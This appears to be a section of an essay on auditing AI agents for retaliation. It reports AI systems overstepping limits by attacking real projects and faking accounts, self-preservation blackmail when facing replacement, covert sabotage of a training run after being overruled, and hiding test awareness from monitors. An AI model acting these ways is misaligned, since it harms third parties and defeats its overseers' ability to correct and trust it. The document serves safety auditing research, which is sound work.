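The easiest audit would be to ask the agent what it would do if another agent refused its demand. A security incident in July 2026 led to a careful test of how well a model's answers match its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a simulated network, and the model had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

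In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when the project's maintainer rejected the code, the model created fake accounts to vouch for it. The maintainer refused again, and the model ran out of time.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run without internet access:

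1. They took the model's summary of its work so far, from just before it submitted the malicious code.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.
3. In some runs, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI system simulated the results of its actions.
4. In others, they asked the model whether the attack was within the scope of its task and whether it would harm a real person.

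After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

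Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives the auditor a second kind of self-report. In runs where a model attacked, its reasoning mentioned harm to real people only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was part of the simulation, partly because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but human developers use such files too. When the researchers asked models whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument they found supported the answer that would let the attack continue.

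Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it can mislead anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. An agent that strikes after a refusal might similarly convince itself that the other agent owed it money. The auditor should therefore check such claims against the enforcer's list of entitlements and the agent's records.

Anthropic's replays suggest that timing matters too. Infobae reports that when researchers added a warning about harm to real people to the model's notes before an attack began, the share of runs in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. An auditor who tests agents only at the start of an encounter could therefore miss retaliation that appears after a long negotiation. Some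 tests should start partway through, with notes from a real encounter in which the agent has already made its demand.

The attack on the software project wasn't retaliation, because it began before the maintainer had refused anything and the fake accounts offered false reassurance instead of threats. But the replays show that an agent's denial is weak evidence of what it will do. An admission is more useful, because it gives the auditor a specific situation to test.

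### When models recognise a test

Running the agent avoids unreliable answers, unless the agent can tell it is being tested. An agent that behaves well only in tests has what Duclaux and colleagues call an undetectable deviation.

Models increasingly mention that they may be in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that signs of test awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Covert harmful behavior became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it.

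Järviniemi and colleagues looked for the same problem in a larger experiment, with 100 simulated hacking challenges. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and read its reasoning to see why it stopped short in other runs:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short | Stated that its tools' results were fake |
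|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

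The newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, or whether they act as intended. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from being better at guessing that they were being tested. Suspicion doesn't always prevent attacks, since GPT-6 Astra attacked in about a third of runs even though it usually stated that its surroundings were fake.

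A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers included testing alignment. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so we can't tell from these figures how often the model recognised the test unprompted.

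GPT-5.5's score of 0% offers limited reassurance, because the model mostly stopped when it met or expected practical obstacles. An auditor should make retaliation easy in the test, because otherwise an agent that is willing to extort but bad at it will look peaceful.

Tests are less likely to reveal retaliation when the agent can recognise them. Suppose A strikes after 70% of refusals in real encounters, which is enough to make B pay 3, but never strikes when it recognises a test. If A recognises 45% of tests, an auditor who refuses it 20 times will almost certainly see a strike. If A recognises 95%, the auditor has a 49% chance of seeing no strikes in 20 tests and needs 85 tests to bring that chance below 5%. If A recognises every test, running more tests won't help.

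The auditor has one advantage over someone testing for hidden behavior in general. An extorter earns nothing unless it threatens real targets, so it has to distinguish them from test agents. The enforcer can make this difficult by giving its test agents ordinary registrations, real money and a normal trading history, then sending them into the market to refuse demands. A model can spot a simulation more easily than test agents like these. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay results because it was too suspicious, even though the replays started from a real transcript.

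Even realistic tests would leave some uncertainty. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test, so a lack of comments about being tested will become weaker evidence over time that a model hasn't noticed.

### Auditing models with planted secrets

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its internal activity. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks that activity into many features, some of which correspond to ideas a person can recognise. If this worked well enough, an auditor could find retaliation without triggering it.

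Researchers test auditing methods by planting a secret in a model and asking auditors to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams without telling them the objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarizes this work, noting that sparse autoencoders could recover the hidden objective but asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

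Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end. An examination succeeded if any of the ten was right:

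| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing raw text from many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many conversations in which the investigator writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

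The three best methods only fed text to the model and read its output. In each, a second AI system generated varied inputs, and without that help they did no better than chat. Tools that examined the model's internals improved results for some models but not others, and sparse autoencoders provided little benefit. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence from a tool or couldn't separate it from noise. The figures may therefore reflect the abilities of the investigator, a small model, as much as the quality of the tools.

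The success of the audits depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of examinations for some groups of models but was barely better than chat for others. An enforcer couldn't rely on an average success rate, since an owner with something to hide would choose the kind of training that is hardest to audit.

Lamerton and Roger studied a narrower secret. They trained models of three sizes to encourage harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user had already expressed certain extreme views. In conversations that met both conditions, the models did this about 70% of the time. They almost never did so for other politicians. Auditors who knew different amounts about the secret then tried five ways of questioning each model, with 30 responses per method:

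| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate of any method |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0% |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician who benefits | 17% |

When the auditor knew both the condition and the politician, an automated investigator brought out the behavior in 40% to 50% of conversations. But the smallest model gave similar answers in 70% of conversations before this training. To separate loyalty from general bad behavior, the researchers swapped in four other politicians. The medium-sized model showed the behavior in 18% of responses for the politician it was loyal to and 4% to 8% for the others.

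This experiment resembles extortion in which an agent punishes people only for refusing one patron's demands. Like the auditors who detected nothing, an auditor would know that refusals are the trigger but not whose demands matter. Testing every combination of 50 possible patrons and 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations each, would take 50,000 conversations. Victims could help, since a threat works only if they know whose demand to meet. A single victim could give the auditor the patron's name, and the auditor could then swap in other names to see whether the agent treats that patron differently.

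Access to the training data may help even more. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate samples of the data for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, 5 of the 7 samples it gave the highest rating came from the harmful part, compared with 1 of 3 when about 3% was harmful. These counts are small, but even one harmful sample would give an auditor a reason to look further. They caution that a more sophisticated attacker could evade this check, and they didn't test methods that examine a model's internals.

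Jordan Taylor, one of the AISI researchers who investigated the Mythos 5 incident, is more optimistic about current methods. Taylor thinks auditors can usually find hidden goals that a model knows it has, but that this may become much harder as models become more capable. The results on narrow loyalties don't necessarily contradict this, because a model can learn a response to one rare situation without being able to describe it.

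None of these experiments involved planting a policy of harming agents that refuse a demand. To look for such a policy, an auditor could search for a feature that is active when another agent refuses, turn it off, and see whether the audited agent still harms the one that refused. This would be a paired-run test inside the network. The auditor could also turn off features associated with being in a test. This might reveal retaliation that an ordinary test would miss, since Hobbhahn reports that covert harm rose when researchers removed test awareness. But it could also make the audit worse, as a similar attempt to make models more honest did in AuditBench.

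### Threats that models have made

Language models have made threats in experiments without being trained to. In a test that Anthropic reported in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 learned from emails that a newer model might soon replace it, then threatened to leak private information about the engineer responsible. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that the model did this in 84% of runs, even when it was told that its replacement had similar values. Researchers later found blackmail in similar experiments with models from several other companies.

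*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In new experiments set in simulated workplaces, models secretly sabotaged research, helped with fraud, mislabelled data to influence later results, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

In the sabotage experiment, an AI agent had objected to a planned training run, and the project leader overruled it and restricted where it could post. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the run in 19 of 20 trials and concealed the interference in 11. In 12 trials it mentioned that the situation might be a test, more often than any other model did. It concealed its interference in 7 of those 12 trials and in 4 of the other 8, so its suspicion made little visible difference.

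This sabotage followed a refusal, but it doesn't clearly meet the conditions for a retaliation clause. The agent was trying to stop the training run, and because the sabotage was secret, it couldn't pressure anyone into changing their mind. An auditor could test for punishment by giving the agent a way to harm the project leader that wouldn't affect the run.

Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident that comes closer to retaliation. An autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to force a reversal, though the maintainer was entitled to reject the code. If the agent would have left the maintainer alone after an acceptance, its policy contained a retaliation clause.

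These look like one-off choices. In each case the agent decided what to do after a conflict arose, and nothing in the accounts suggests that it had settled on a threat beforehand. The matplotlib maintainer couldn't have known about the attack when rejecting the code, so the prospect of it didn't influence that decision.

But a policy covers every situation an agent might meet, whether or not the agent has planned for it. If a model with a given prompt blackmails people in 84% of runs, its policy already contains that response before the first email arrives. An auditor can find it by creating the situation repeatedly. The 84% figure covers only threats, so an auditor would also need to measure how often the model carries them out. If the model did nothing after the engineer refused, it would be bluffing, and anyone who knew this could ignore its threats.

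Standing retaliation is more plausible in the pricing experiments, where agents meet every period. Fish and colleagues found that their agents' plans often expressed a wish to avoid price wars. They also estimated how each price depended on the two previous ones:

```
price now = constant + a × own last price
                     + b × rival's last price
```

A positive b means that an agent charges less after its rival does. The estimates of a and b were both positive, and larger with the prompt that produced higher prices. This fits a policy of punishing price cuts, but an agent that simply copies its rival, or wants to keep its share of customers, would also have a positive b. The experiment with replaced notes is stronger evidence that fear of a price war raises prices. But it shows how an agent reacts to punishment it expects, and its rival might never carry out that punishment.

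Garra also tested ways to bring prices down. A warning in the prompt reduced high prices but didn't eliminate them. Subtracting expected damages from the agents' profits, a method based on Harrington's work on cartels, brought prices close to the competitive level. An enforcer could deduct expected fines from the results an agent sees, without retraining it. This would work only if the agent responds to payoffs, and Mythos 5's persistence suggests that some agents may prioritize finishing a task over payoffs.

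### Having the model write its policy as code

If nobody can read a network's policy, the network could write one that people can read. A language model would write a program, the auditor would inspect the program, and the program would then act in the model's place. Lin and colleagues tested a version of this idea with OpenAI's o4-mini. Two agents took turns:

1. The model read the program that the other agent was using.
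2. It wrote a program in response.
3. The researchers ran the program to find errors and measure its payoff against the other agent.
4. The model used the results to improve the program, and the process repeated.

In three simple games where both players always receive the same payoff, the agents quickly found the best outcome. In one game, each agent would get 11 if they chose the right pair of actions but lose 30 if they chose some mismatched pairs. They reached the best total, 22, immediately.

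A harder game required two agents to move around a grid and pick up food together. Some attempts came close to the best known score, but average results were unstable and worsened in later rounds. Some programs didn't run. Lin and colleagues therefore kept the best pair of programs from any round, rather than the last pair.

The players in these games had no reason to threaten each other, because both did best under the same outcome. The experiment shows that a language model can express a workable strategy as code in simple settings. It doesn't show whether a model that could gain from making threats would write them into that code.

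In this design, only the model reads the other agent's program, so A's model could retaliate through the program it chooses to write. To prevent this, the enforcer could require each model to submit its program before seeing anyone else's. Any retaliation would then have to be a condition in the code, where taint analysis, paired runs or a proof could find it.

Nothing in the experiment ties the model to its code except that the researchers ran the program and nothing else. The replays of Mythos 5 show why this matters, since a model can describe an acceptable course of action and then take another. Outside an experiment, an enforcer would need to ensure that:

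- only the program can use the agent's accounts and tools, so that the model can't strike separately
- the program doesn't ask the model to decide how to treat other agents, which would bring the unreadable weights back into the policy
- attestation shows that the audited program is the one running
- any replacement goes through a new audit.

These requirements would sacrifice much of what makes language models useful, since a fixed program can't negotiate freely or handle a request that its author didn't foresee. A compromise is to let the model act but put a short, readable program between it and any action that could do harm:

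```
before each action by the model:
    if it leaves every other agent at or above
            its baseline:
        allow it
    else if the official record shows that the target
            took A's property:
        allow it
    else:
        block it
```

The program takes its facts from a record that the model can't edit, so it won't allow a strike just because the model concludes that B is a thief or a simulation. The auditor has to check that the program correctly predicts which actions cause harm, which is difficult when the harm is indirect, as when the agent pays B's supplier to sell elsewhere. The auditor doesn't have to interpret the model's weights.

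Even with this program running, A's model could still tell B that it will strike. If B can read the program and confirm that it is running, B knows A won't carry out the threat and can refuse. A target that can't check might comply anyway, like the language models that gave in to pointless threats, so the enforcer would also have to make the program easy for targets to verify.
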